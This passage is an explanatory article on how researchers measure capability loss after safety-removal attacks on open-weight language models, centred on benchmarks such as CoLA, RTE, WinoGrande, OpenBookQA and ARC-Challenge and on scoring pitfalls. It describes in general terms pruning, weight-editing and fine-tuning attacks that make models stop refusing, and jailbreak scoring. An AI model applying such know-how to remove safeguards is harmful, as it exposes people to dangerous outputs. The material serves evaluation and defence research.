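# Measuring capability loss after safety-removal attacks with small benchmark suites

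## What a safety-removal attack is, and why its side effects are measured

A safety-removal attack is a change to a language model's weights or internal activations that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations are the intermediate values it computes each time it processes text. Anyone who can download a model can change both, so the subject mostly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Papers on such attacks usually report that the model now answers harmful requests and still does everything else about as well as before. They normally support the second claim by comparing the model's scores on a few short standard tests before and after the attack.

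Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. At this stage it is called a base model, and it has no settled habit of refusing. Developers then train it further on examples of good conduct, including polite refusals. In an example from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the trained models refuse to give instructions for making explosives, while the base models might not. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three different methods to train the same base models to refuse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one test set. Training reduced this to 34.3%, 6.7% or 1.2%, depending on the method. The version that reached 1.2% also refused 34.4% of a set of harmless prompts that looked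 suspicious, compared with 6.0% for the base model.

A safety-removal attack does not obviously delete what the model knows. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on one such attack, compares refusal training to a gatekeeper who blocks unsafe content without removing it. If this comparison is right, the model should be as capable after the attack as before, but this prediction has to be checked on the modified model.

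Safety-removal attacks come in three broad kinds. Pruning attacks disable a small part of the network that contributes to refusals. Weight-editing attacks change the model's stored numbers directly, so that the internal signal behind a refusal no longer has an effect. Fine-tuning attacks continue the model's training on material that leads it to comply. All three interfere with parts of the model that it may also use for harmless tasks, so some damage to its other abilities can be expected.

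### The terms of the comparison

The original model is the model before the attack, and the modified model is the same model afterwards. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share of those questions that a model answers correctly. Attack papers use the word utility for performance on harmless tasks, which they usually measure as average accuracy over a few benchmarks.

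The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. Researchers classify each response with either a judge model, which is a second language model, or a rule, which is usually a list of refusal phrases. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave each model 100 harmful prompts and counted a success whenever the response contained none of the phrases on their list. Wu and colleagues used a judge model, checked it with another, and had a human remove gibberish responses.

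A loss of accuracy can be given in percentage points or as a relative percentage, and readers easily confuse the two. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, the drop is 6 percentage points, or 10% relative, because 6 is a tenth of 60. Unless a drop is labeled relative, it is best read as the original score minus the modified score, in points, but not every paper follows this convention. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well models withstand safety-removal attacks, caps the acceptable loss of utility at 10% and means 10% relative.

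### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

A model that produces nonsense does not refuse. Under a phrase-matching rule, then, nonsense counts as a successful attack.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how far this can distort a result. They studied jailbreaks, which change the prompt rather than the model, but the scoring problem is the same. One of their eight attacks translated each harmful request into a language with little text online, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a judge model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests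 100 times. Phrase matching found at least one "success" for every request, and the judge model found at least one for half of them. The researchers note that disagreement between two scoring methods does not establish which one is wrong, but a response that only translates the request does not answer it.

Classifiers that look for harmful content make the opposite error. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP*, a study of defences against weight editing, that such a classifier counts evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe. So whether a broken model is recorded as a successful attack or a successful defence can depend on the scoring method.

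Safety-removal attacks do sometimes break the model. In one version of their edit, Wei and colleagues removed the parts of Llama2-7B-chat that mattered most for safety, without regard to whether the model needed them for anything else. The model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%, a drop of 23 points, or 40% relative. Three of the benchmarks offer two possible answers and three offer four, so random guessing would average 37.5%, and the edited model did no better than that on these tests. They suggest that the edit impaired the model's ability to produce grammatical text, including refusals.

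Hossain and colleagues found the same thing when they searched for the attack settings that gave the highest harmfulness score, without limiting how much capability the model could lose. Under one attack, the settings they found cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. *NeuroStrike* (2025), which describes a pruning attack, lists one model that stopped giving proper responses when it was pruned further.

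One remedy is to grade the writing itself. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a judge model to rate coherence from 0 (repetitive loops and gibberish) to 1. Brugere and colleagues score both coherence and directness, meaning whether the reply addresses the request at all. They surveyed earlier defences against weight editing and found one report of a coherence measure and none of directness. Most authors have relied on benchmark accuracy instead, which easily catches a collapse like the ones above, but it is much less clear whether it catches smaller damage.

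### Who needs the measurement

To judge how dangerous a model is once its refusals have been removed, evaluators need to know whether it will answer dangerous requests and whether its answers are any good. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that developers of open-weight models typically test only the version with its refusals intact, although anyone can remove them after release. Their toolkit tests both versions. For each, it multiplies the rate at which the model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The difference between the two products is the "safety gap".

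A hypothetical example shows why both compliance and accuracy matter. Suppose an attack raises a model's compliance from 5% to 90%. If accuracy stays at 60%, the product of the two rises from 0.03 to 0.54. If the attack also damages the model so badly that it guesses at random among four options, accuracy falls to 25% and the product is 0.225. That is less than half of 0.54, so ignoring the damage would greatly overstate the danger. But it is also more than seven times the starting value, so the product can mislead unless it is compared with what guessing would score.

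Side effects also matter when testing defences, because an attack that gets past a defence only by ruining the model is weak evidence that the defence has failed. The defence may also damage the model before any attack. Hossain and colleagues report that a defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro without being attacked, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. They traced 8 points of the loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Papers in this field now routinely report capability scores before and after an attack alongside refusal rates. For example, *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) compares an undefended model with a defended one. Under one of its attack settings, both stayed within 1.5 points of their earlier scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

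The third group makes a claim about how models work internally. If someone can remove refusals without damaging anything else, then safety and capability are separable, meaning that refusals depend on parts of the network that ordinary competence doesn't need. Wei and colleagues argue for this, and think it helps explain why safety training is so brittle. After one of their more careful edits, attack success rates ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 across three settings, and average accuracy was 0.58, the same as the original model's to two decimal places. In another case, they removed less than 3% of the weights and brought the attack success rate close to 1 while accuracy stayed above 0.5. They treat 0.5 as reasonable utility, which is a lenient threshold because guessing gives 0.375.

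The utility score is half of the evidence for a claim of this kind, because if accuracy had fallen along with the refusals, the experiment would have pointed to entanglement between refusal and capability. *Willing but Unable* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that write code, calling the two properties willingness and capability. It uses 1,260 outputs from models of three sizes, with and without their refusals, and records separately whether the model refused, whether it produced a complete piece of code, and whether the code was syntactically valid. Whether refusal can be separated from capability is still an open question. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem wanted refusals that were separable from capability, spread widely through the network, and correctable by small edits, but none of their three training methods achieved all three at once.

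### Where the paired suite comes from

The small set of benchmarks in these papers comes from model compression rather than safety research. Engineers delete weights to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model, then check what the model has lost. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the average accuracy of original and pruned models on seven tasks from the LM Evaluation Harness, a program by the research group EleutherAI that runs many benchmarks uniformly. The tasks were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. Removing half the weights lowered the average accuracy of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model from 59.99% to 54.21%, but that of the 65-billion-weight version only from 66.97% to 66.67%.

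*QK-Wanda* (2026), a pruning paper, still uses seven tasks for this purpose: BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. All are short tests of reading, common sense or school science with a fixed choice of answers. They take little compute to run, and hardly any of their questions give a model reason to refuse.

Wei and colleagues applied the practice to safety. Some of their edits were a form of pruning, so the pruning researchers' measure was a natural choice, and they cite the 2023 paper for it. They used six tasks: BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. They compared each modified model's average accuracy on these tasks with its attack success rate, and counted an edit as precise when the attack success rate was high and the accuracy had barely changed.

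Attack papers from 2025 use nearly the same set. *NeuroStrike* keeps five of the six tests and replaces BoolQ with CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. Wu and colleagues make the same replacement and also drop HellaSwag, which leaves CoLA, RTE, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The suite looks more inherited than designed for this purpose. It came into use to detect the widespread damage caused by deleting half a network, and is now used to detect the side effects of changing a few per cent of it. The smaller the change, the more careful the comparison has to be.

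### The order of work

A careful comparison uses only tasks on which the original model does clearly better than guessing, since a model cannot lose an ability it never had. The original and attacked models answer the same questions with the same prompts, software and scoring rule, so that the attack is the only difference between the two runs. Subtracting the attacked model's scores from the original's gives the drop on each task, and averaging these gives the overall drop. A significance test follows, because a two-point difference on a few hundred questions may be due to chance.

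An unchanged average score can hide changes, because the modified model may have lost some correct answers and gained as many others. The evaluator checks for such changes, then adds tests of abilities that short multiple-choice questions don't measure, such as writing at length or following instructions. The evaluator also tests how competently the modified model answers requests that the original model refused.

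## Choosing the benchmarks: what CoLA, RTE, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge test

The five tasks that Wu and colleagues used are typical of attack papers. CoLA tests grammar, RTE tests inference from a short text, WinoGrande tests common sense, and OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge test school science. Researchers released all five in their present form in 2018 and 2019 to challenge systems much weaker than those now tested on them.

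The makers of a benchmark usually divide its questions into a training set, a validation set (also called a development set) and a test set. Researchers studying safety-removal attacks mostly test a language model on these tasks without first training it on them, so they need only one of these sets. They normally use the test set if its answers are public and the validation set otherwise.

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no skill could get. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. It is nearly equal to the chance level on most of these tasks, but 19 points higher on CoLA.

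### CoLA

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 English sentences, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected them from 23 linguistics works, including several textbooks. Linguists invent such sentences to show where a rule of grammar applies, and the label is nearly always the linguist's published judgment. An item like "The parcel was delivered the neighbour by" would be labeled unacceptable. Many real items are subtler, such as "Usually, any lion is majestic", which is also labeled unacceptable.

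CoLA is close to a pure test of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that break only rules taught in school, such as the one against ending with a preposition, and sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world. They also replaced rare words with common ones.

CoLA's test labels are private, so evaluators normally score the 1,043 validation sentences. Of these, 721 (69.1%) are labeled acceptable, compared with 70.5% of the whole corpus. A model that always answers "acceptable" therefore gets 69.1% accuracy, well above the chance level of 50%.

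Some of CoLA's labels are doubtful. Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics doctoral students, all native English speakers, judge 200 of the sentences. The students' majority verdict contradicted the label 13% of the time. Errors in converting printed pages to text may account for two of those 13 percentage points, and the researchers attributed the rest to missing context and dialect differences. So a score in the high eighties may be about as good as the labels allow.

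### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A model can raise its accuracy on CoLA just by answering "acceptable" more often, so Warstadt and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks that includes CoLA and RTE, made MCC the official metric for CoLA. MCC measures how closely the model's answers follow the labels. It is 1 when every answer is right, −1 when every answer is wrong, and 0 on average when the answers are unrelated to the labels, however common one label is.

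To compute it, take "acceptable" as the positive answer and count four things:

- TP: acceptable sentences that the model calls acceptable
- TN: unacceptable sentences that it calls unacceptable
- FP: unacceptable sentences that it calls acceptable
- FN: acceptable sentences that it calls unacceptable

Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A model that always answers "acceptable" has TP = 721, FP = 322, TN = 0 and FN = 0, so its accuracy is 721/1,043, or 69.1%. The numerator of its Matthews correlation coefficient is 721 × 0 − 322 × 0 = 0. The denominator is also 0, because the model never answers "unacceptable", and the coefficient is then set to 0 by convention. This matches the result for a model that answers "acceptable" for a random 90% of the sentences. With that model's expected counts, TP × TN equals FP × FN, so the numerator is 0 but the denominator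 is not, and the coefficient is 0 without the convention.

In a before-and-after comparison, accuracy can stay put while the coefficient collapses. Here is a made-up example:

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences judged correctly | 560 of 721 | 721 of 721 |
| Unacceptable sentences judged correctly | 161 of 322 | 0 of 322 |
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0 |

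The original model catches half of the bad sentences and the modified model catches none, yet the drop in accuracy is zero.

This problem occurs in the attack literature. Wu and colleagues report plain accuracy for CoLA, and they count the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as preserved because it was 69.7% both before and after their attack. On 1,043 sentences that would be 727 correct answers, six more than a model would get by calling every sentence acceptable. It therefore isn't clear that the original model was judging grammar at all. The Matthews correlation coefficient would have helped to show whether it was.

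### RTE

RTE stands for Recognizing Textual Entailment. The model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, if the first text is "The museum, which opened in 1954, moved to a larger building last spring" and the second is "The museum has changed its location", the correct answer is yes.

RTE's questions come from a series of annual competitions and use texts from news stories and Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues merged the data from four of the competitions. Some of the original data had three labels: the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They combined the last two as "not entailment". If the first text says that a museum moved, "The museum never moved" and "The museum charges no entrance fee" would both get this label, although the first text contradicts only one of them. If an attack damaged a model's ability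 to tell those two cases apart, RTE would not show it.

RTE's metric is accuracy, and evaluators usually compute it on the validation set, which has only 277 pairs. The second text follows from the first in 146 pairs, so the majority baseline is 52.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

RTE's main weakness is its small size. Each question is worth 0.36 points, so a two-point drop is a net loss of five or six answers. Shortcuts are another possible concern, since in some datasets of this type a program can often guess the label from the second text alone. Wang and colleagues checked for this in a separate set of diagnostic pairs that they wrote. They trained two simple classifiers on only the second texts from other datasets, and these scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic pairs, which is close to guessing among three possible labels. An evaluator can run a similar check on RTE by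 hiding the first text from the original model. A score well above 53% would suggest that the model doesn't need to compare the texts.

### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. By 2019, language models were solving about 90% of one version of the challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) doubted that the models had acquired common sense, so they built *WinoGrande* as a larger and harder replacement.

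Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. An invented example is "Priya watered the fern more often than the cactus because the _ needed a lot of moisture", with the options "fern" and "cactus". Replacing "a lot of" with "very little" changes the answer from "fern" to "cactus". Crowd workers wrote the sentences in such pairs, called twins. A model that ignores the changed words will give the same answer to both twins and get one of them wrong.

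Sakaguchi and colleagues then removed questions that looked too easy for a machine. They used a language model called RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers to predict the answer from those numbers, and dropped the questions whose answers the classifiers predicted most reliably. Some of these questions could be answered by matching tone. For example, if a child loves one toy and ignores another, a pleasant word after the blank points to the loved toy. The filtering left 12,282 questions.

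WinoGrande's test answers are private, so papers usually report results on the 1,267 validation questions. The two answers are about equally common, so chance and the majority baseline are both about 50%. The metric is accuracy, and people score 94%. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained models on only the end of each sentence, starting just before the blank, the models scored about 52%, which suggests that the words nearest the blank do not usually reveal the answer.

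*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of the whole line of work, says that many of the filtered questions do not meet the original criteria for a Winograd puzzle. It also mentions a system that reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The filter often removed one twin and kept the other, so the remaining question lost the protection that twins offer. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions without a twin at about a third, while the review puts it at slightly more than half.

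In *WinoWhat*, a more recent audit of the validation set, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found 82 questions (6.5%) that were unfit for use, for instance because of grammatical errors. They reworded the others so that the blank came at the end of the sentence, and tested ten models on both versions. All ten scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded questions. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. In the Pythia family of models, accuracy on the original wording rose from 54% for the smallest model to 63% for the largest, but on the new wording it stayed at 52% or 53%.

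Moving the blank also changed how the scoring works, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the models rely on shortcuts. With the original wording, the scoring program compares how probable the words after the blank are under each option. With the new wording, it compares how probable the options themselves are. Gevers and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap. Some of the new sentences may also be poor, since all three annotators accepted only 85 in a sample of 100.

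Leakage into training data seems to be a small problem here. Gevers and colleagues searched two large public training collections for the validation questions. They found none in one and 22 (1.7%) in the other, all from academic papers. Models trained on the second collection did not do significantly better on those 22. Nobody outside the company can run this search for models whose training data is secret.

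A WinoGrande score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the questions. Wu and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE at 13.0% both before and after their attack, though guessing would give 50%. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, so the scoring program probably failed to read most of the answers. Whatever the cause, the unchanged score is no evidence that the model's common sense survived.

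### OpenBookQA

Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled this benchmark on exams in which students may consult a textbook. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. To write a question, a crowd worker took one fact and combined it with a piece of everyday knowledge. An invented question of this type is:

Which of these would best help a lost hiker signal to a plane on a sunny day? (A) a wool scarf (B) a polished tin lid (C) a paper map (D) a wooden spoon

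The science fact is that shiny surfaces reflect light, and the everyday knowledge is that a polished lid is shiny. Evaluators usually give the model only the question, without the science fact, so in practice the exam is closed-book.

The worker had to revise each question until two simple programs got it wrong. Five other workers then tried to answer it, and the question was kept if at least four got it right. Of 8,140 questions, 5,957 passed. The researchers also shuffled the options, because option A was the correct answer in 69% of the workers' drafts.

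Papers normally report accuracy on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, whose answers are public. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The options are shuffled, so always choosing the most common answer position scores only slightly higher. People score about 92%.

OpenBookQA's weak point is its wrong answers. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose among the four options without seeing the question, and it was right 49.6% of the time. People find it hard to invent three good wrong answers, and some options, such as "flying cats", are unlikely to be the answer to any science question. The researchers also examined 100 training questions and found that 21 did not need the science fact, including one about the colour of clouds on a rainy day.

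OpenBookQA is also close to saturated, meaning that good models get nearly everything right. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports a score of 96% for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B when the prompt listed all four options. That was above the human score, and open-weight models have improved a good deal since.

### ARC-Challenge

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, takes its name from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 multiple-choice questions from real school science tests, for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. An invented example in the same style is:

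On a humid day, drops of water form on the outside of a cold glass. Where does this water come from? (A) the ice in the glass (B) the air around the glass (C) the table under the glass (D) the glass itself

The Challenge set consists of the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an option. The other chose the option whose words most often appeared near the words of the question. In one question, pupils have to choose the property of a mineral that they can determine just by looking. The answer is luster, but the second program failed because "mineral" often appears near "hardness", which is a wrong option.

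Evaluators score ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions by accuracy. A few questions have three or five options rather than four, and Clark and colleagues report that random guessing scores 25.02%. Always choosing the same letter scores only slightly higher.

ARC-Challenge questions cover a wider range than those in OpenBookQA. In a sample of 100, Clark and colleagues found questions about definitions, natural processes, the purpose of organs, the design of experiments and simple genetics. Some require combining several facts, and others require comparing the answer options.

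No system that Clark and colleagues tried on ARC-Challenge in 2018 did significantly better than guessing, but the benchmark is no longer so difficult. Borchmann measured 93% for Llama 3.1 70B when the model could see all the options, and 64% when it had to assess each option separately. The scores differ partly because about 31% of the questions are hard to answer without seeing the alternatives. For example, you can't tell whether a puppy has the greatest mass without knowing what the other animals are. A published ARC-Challenge score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

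Researchers still use the benchmark to evaluate new models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it in English and in an Italian machine translation.

### How these flaws affect a measured drop

Most criticism of these benchmarks is about whether a high score proves that a model has common sense or understands science. A before-and-after comparison doesn't require that proof, because both models answer the same flawed questions. The flaws can still distort the comparison, and most of them make damage look smaller than it is.

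Take wrong labels on a two-option task such as CoLA. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong and *a* the model's true accuracy. The model gets credit in two cases: when it is right and the label is right, and when both are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

Subtracting the modified model's score from the original's removes the first *e*, so the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). If all of the disputed 13% of CoLA labels were wrong, the factor would be 0.74, and a true drop of 10 points would be measured as 7.4. The real effect is probably smaller, since many of those labels reflect dialect or missing context.

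Shortcuts raise the score that a badly damaged model can still get. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 50% on OpenBookQA, where chance is 25%. Its score is still above chance by almost half as much as before, but the model may have lost nearly all of its ability to use the question and still reject silly options. Mihaylov and colleagues' network scored roughly 50% from the answer options alone. That network had trained on thousands of OpenBookQA questions, though, and a language model without that training might not exploit the options as well.

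If benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, the measured drop in capability could be too small or too large. The model might still recall a memorised answer after losing the skill to work it out, or an edit might disturb the memory and leave the skill intact. The little evidence available is about WinoGrande and suggests that few questions are affected.

A benchmark that a model has nearly saturated can still reveal damage, because a score of 95% has more room to fall than one near the baseline. But a strong model may answer easy questions so confidently that moderate damage doesn't change its answers. Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 92.3% on ARC-Challenge both before and after the attack, but fell from 88.6% to 74.2% on OpenBookQA. An unchanged score on one easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an attack did no damage.

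### Why researchers keep using the suite

The five tasks contain only 4,259 questions in total, so running them takes little compute. The data is free to download. Every question has a fixed answer, so scoring needs no human graders and no judge model, whose own errors would add to the uncertainty. Other people can also easily repeat the test.

The other main argument is that attack papers share most of their tasks, so researchers can compare a new result with older ones. These comparisons are less reliable than comparisons within one paper, because two papers can use the same benchmark with different metrics or prompt formats. For ARC-Challenge, the format alone can change a score by almost 30 points.

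The suite is a reasonable first check. Because three of the tasks have 1,000 or more questions, it can detect some losses much smaller than a collapse in capability. An evaluator can improve it with little extra work by reporting the Matthews coefficient for CoLA. The table gives the reference figures for each task.

| Task | Skill it samples | Options | Questions usually scored | Chance level | Majority baseline | Usual metric |
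|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judging whether an English sentence is grammatical | 2 | 1,043 (validation) | 50% | 69% | MCC or accuracy |
| RTE | Deciding whether one short text follows from another | 2 | 277 (validation) | 50% | 53% | Accuracy |
| WinoGrande | Using common sense to work out what a sentence refers to | 2 | 1,267 (validation) | 50% | About 50% | Accuracy |
| OpenBookQA | Applying an elementary science fact to an everyday situation | 4 | 500 (test) | 25% | Slightly above 25% | Accuracy |
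| ARC-Challenge | Answering school science questions that need knowledge and some reasoning | Usually 4 | 1,172 (test) | 25% | Slightly above 25% | Accuracy |

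## Running both models under the same conditions

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, cites two published ARC-Challenge scores for Meta's Llama 3 8B: 60.2% on a public leaderboard and 78.6% from Meta. On the leaderboard, the model barely beat the older Llama 2 13B, which scored 59.4%, but in Meta's figures it was 11 points ahead. The results differed because the leaderboard scored each answer option separately, while Meta showed the model all the options at once.

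A before-and-after comparison avoids most of this trouble if both models take the test under the same conditions. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, explain why with a simple equation:

measured change = true change + change in measurement error

Their study is about quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, but the equation holds for any edit. A measurement error that is the same for both models can make a drop look smaller, but only an error that differs between them can create a drop or reverse one. Identical settings remove the most obvious causes of such a difference, but not all of them, because an edit may change how a model handles a particular test format.

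### Settings to fix in advance

An evaluator should write down these settings before scoring either model, and then use them for both.

| Setting | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and split | The exact questions. If they are a sample, both models need the same sample. |
| Prompt wording | Every word, label and space around the question |
| Worked examples | How many solved questions come first, and which ones |
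| Chat template | The markers that show a chat model where each turn begins and ends |
| System prompt | Any standing instructions placed before the conversation |
| Reasoning | Whether the model writes out its working before it answers |
| Decoding | Whether the model always takes the most probable next word or picks at random among likely ones, and how long its answer may be |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the computer uses for each weight and activation |
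| Software and hardware | Program versions, type of processor, and batch size (how many questions the computer processes together) |

Gu and colleagues point out that even a missing space can affect how well a model matches its answer to the listed options, because most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different symbol from the same letter after a space. Worked examples have a larger effect. *Arkios* (2026) reports ARC-Challenge scores between 34.1% and 41.6% for one small English-Nepali model, depending on whether the prompt contained ten worked examples or none and on how the scoring handled answer length. An earlier internal test gave 43.4%, but it used only 500 of the 1,172 questions and left no record of the scoring rule, so the figure is of little use for comparison.

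Fixing the settings in advance also stops an evaluator from trying several setups and reporting the one with the smallest drop. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's candidate answers, fixed its prompt, answer-reading program, sampling settings and protocol before its single paired run on 256 ARC-Challenge questions.

Modified models often come as separate downloads with their own configuration files, which can introduce differences unrelated to the missing refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found an outdated chat template and mismatched quantisation in his own runs. The remedy is to load both models with the original's template and at the same precision, then check that the final prompts match token for token. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.) Copying the original model's score from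 its developer's report and running only the modified model is also unsafe. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, instead ran every original and modified model through one testing program, separate from the tools that made the edits.

### Log-likelihood scoring

Log-likelihood scoring takes as the model's answer the option to which it gives the highest probability. The model doesn't write anything. Consider again the question of where the drops of water on the outside of a cold glass come from. In the version that scores each option separately, the program works as follows:

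1. It gives the model the question, followed by "Answer:", without listing the options.
2. It adds one option and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token in it.
3. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the option's log-likelihood.
4. It does the same for the other three options and picks the one with the highest total.

Suppose the model gives the three words of "the glass itself" probabilities of 0.42, 0.04 and 0.02. Their product is 0.000336, and its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, is about −8.0. The table shows invented figures for all four options. An option with a log-likelihood closer to zero is more probable.

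| Option | Log-likelihood | Characters | Log-likelihood per character | Log-likelihood without the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ice in the glass | −10.0 | 20 | −0.50 | −14.0 | 4.0 |
| **the air around the glass** (correct) | −9.6 | 24 | −0.40 | −15.6 | 6.0 |
| the table under the glass | −14.0 | 25 | −0.56 | −16.5 | 2.5 |
| the glass itself | −8.0 | 16 | −0.50 | −11.0 | 3.0 |

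The program wrongly picks "the glass itself" when it compares raw totals. Every extra word multiplies the probability by another number below one, so short options have an advantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing each total by the option's length in tokens or characters, which gives the right answer here.

For the last two columns, the program also subtracts from each option's score its log-probability after the word "Answer:" alone. This helps options that are correct but use unusual words. The score of option *a* for question *q* is then ln P(*a* | *q*) − ln P(*a* | "Answer:").

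Gu and colleagues compared raw totals, both kinds of length normalisation and the correction for unusual wording on 15 models. The correction gave the best result for 10 of the models on ARC-Challenge and for all 15 on OpenBookQA. The choice of method can change a score substantially. Borchmann measured DeepSeek V2 at 38.6% on OpenBookQA with length normalisation and 62.4% with the correction for unusual wording. The choice makes no difference on WinoGrande, because the program scores the same closing words under both answer options.

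### Showing the options together

In the other common version, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The letters are equally long, so no normalisation is needed, and the model can compare the options with each other. This greatly raises the scores of strong models. Borchmann's result for Llama 3.1 70B on OpenBookQA rose from 48% to 89%.

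Developers seldom say whether they scored each answer option separately or showed the model all the options together. Borchmann ran a dozen models both ways and checked which result matched the published one. Meta appeared to have switched formats between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. When Borchmann tested both models in the same format, the gain was about 7 points with separate scoring and 12 with all the options shown.

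Listing the answer options in the prompt and scoring their letters are separate choices. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) includes a version that lists the options but scores their full text, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of listing them.

Answering with a letter is a separate skill that weak models may lack. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models on ARC-Challenge. The eight weakest scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but above chance when the program scored each option separately. Some models favour one answer position. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, a two-option test in which the correct answer always came first, and it scored 97.5%. When they reversed the options, it scored 0.5%.

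An edit can change such a preference, and then the format affects the measured drop as well as the scores. Abbas and colleagues compressed a larger model from the same family, SmolLM2-1.7B, to 4 bits and scored both versions on that two-option test in four ways, using the same questions each time. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points with length-normalised separate scoring and by 0.8 with raw totals. With letters, it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when they averaged over both orders of the options.

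Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with separate scoring and with letters had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have reached about 0.77. All eight models had fewer than two billion weights, so the disagreement may be smaller in the larger models that attack papers usually test. Even so, a drop found in only one format is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

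Borchmann recommends showing the options for ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, while Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring each option separately for small models. These recommendations are compatible, since strong models can use the option letters and weak ones often can't. Gu and colleagues run both versions and keep each model's better score. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it can hide damage in a before-and-after comparison. If an attack ruined a model's ability to use the letters, the modified model's score would come from the other version, and part of the loss would go unmeasured. It is safer to choose the version on which the original model does well and use it for both models. Saving the score of every option, as Abbas and colleagues advise, lets others recompute the result under a different rule.

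### Generative scoring

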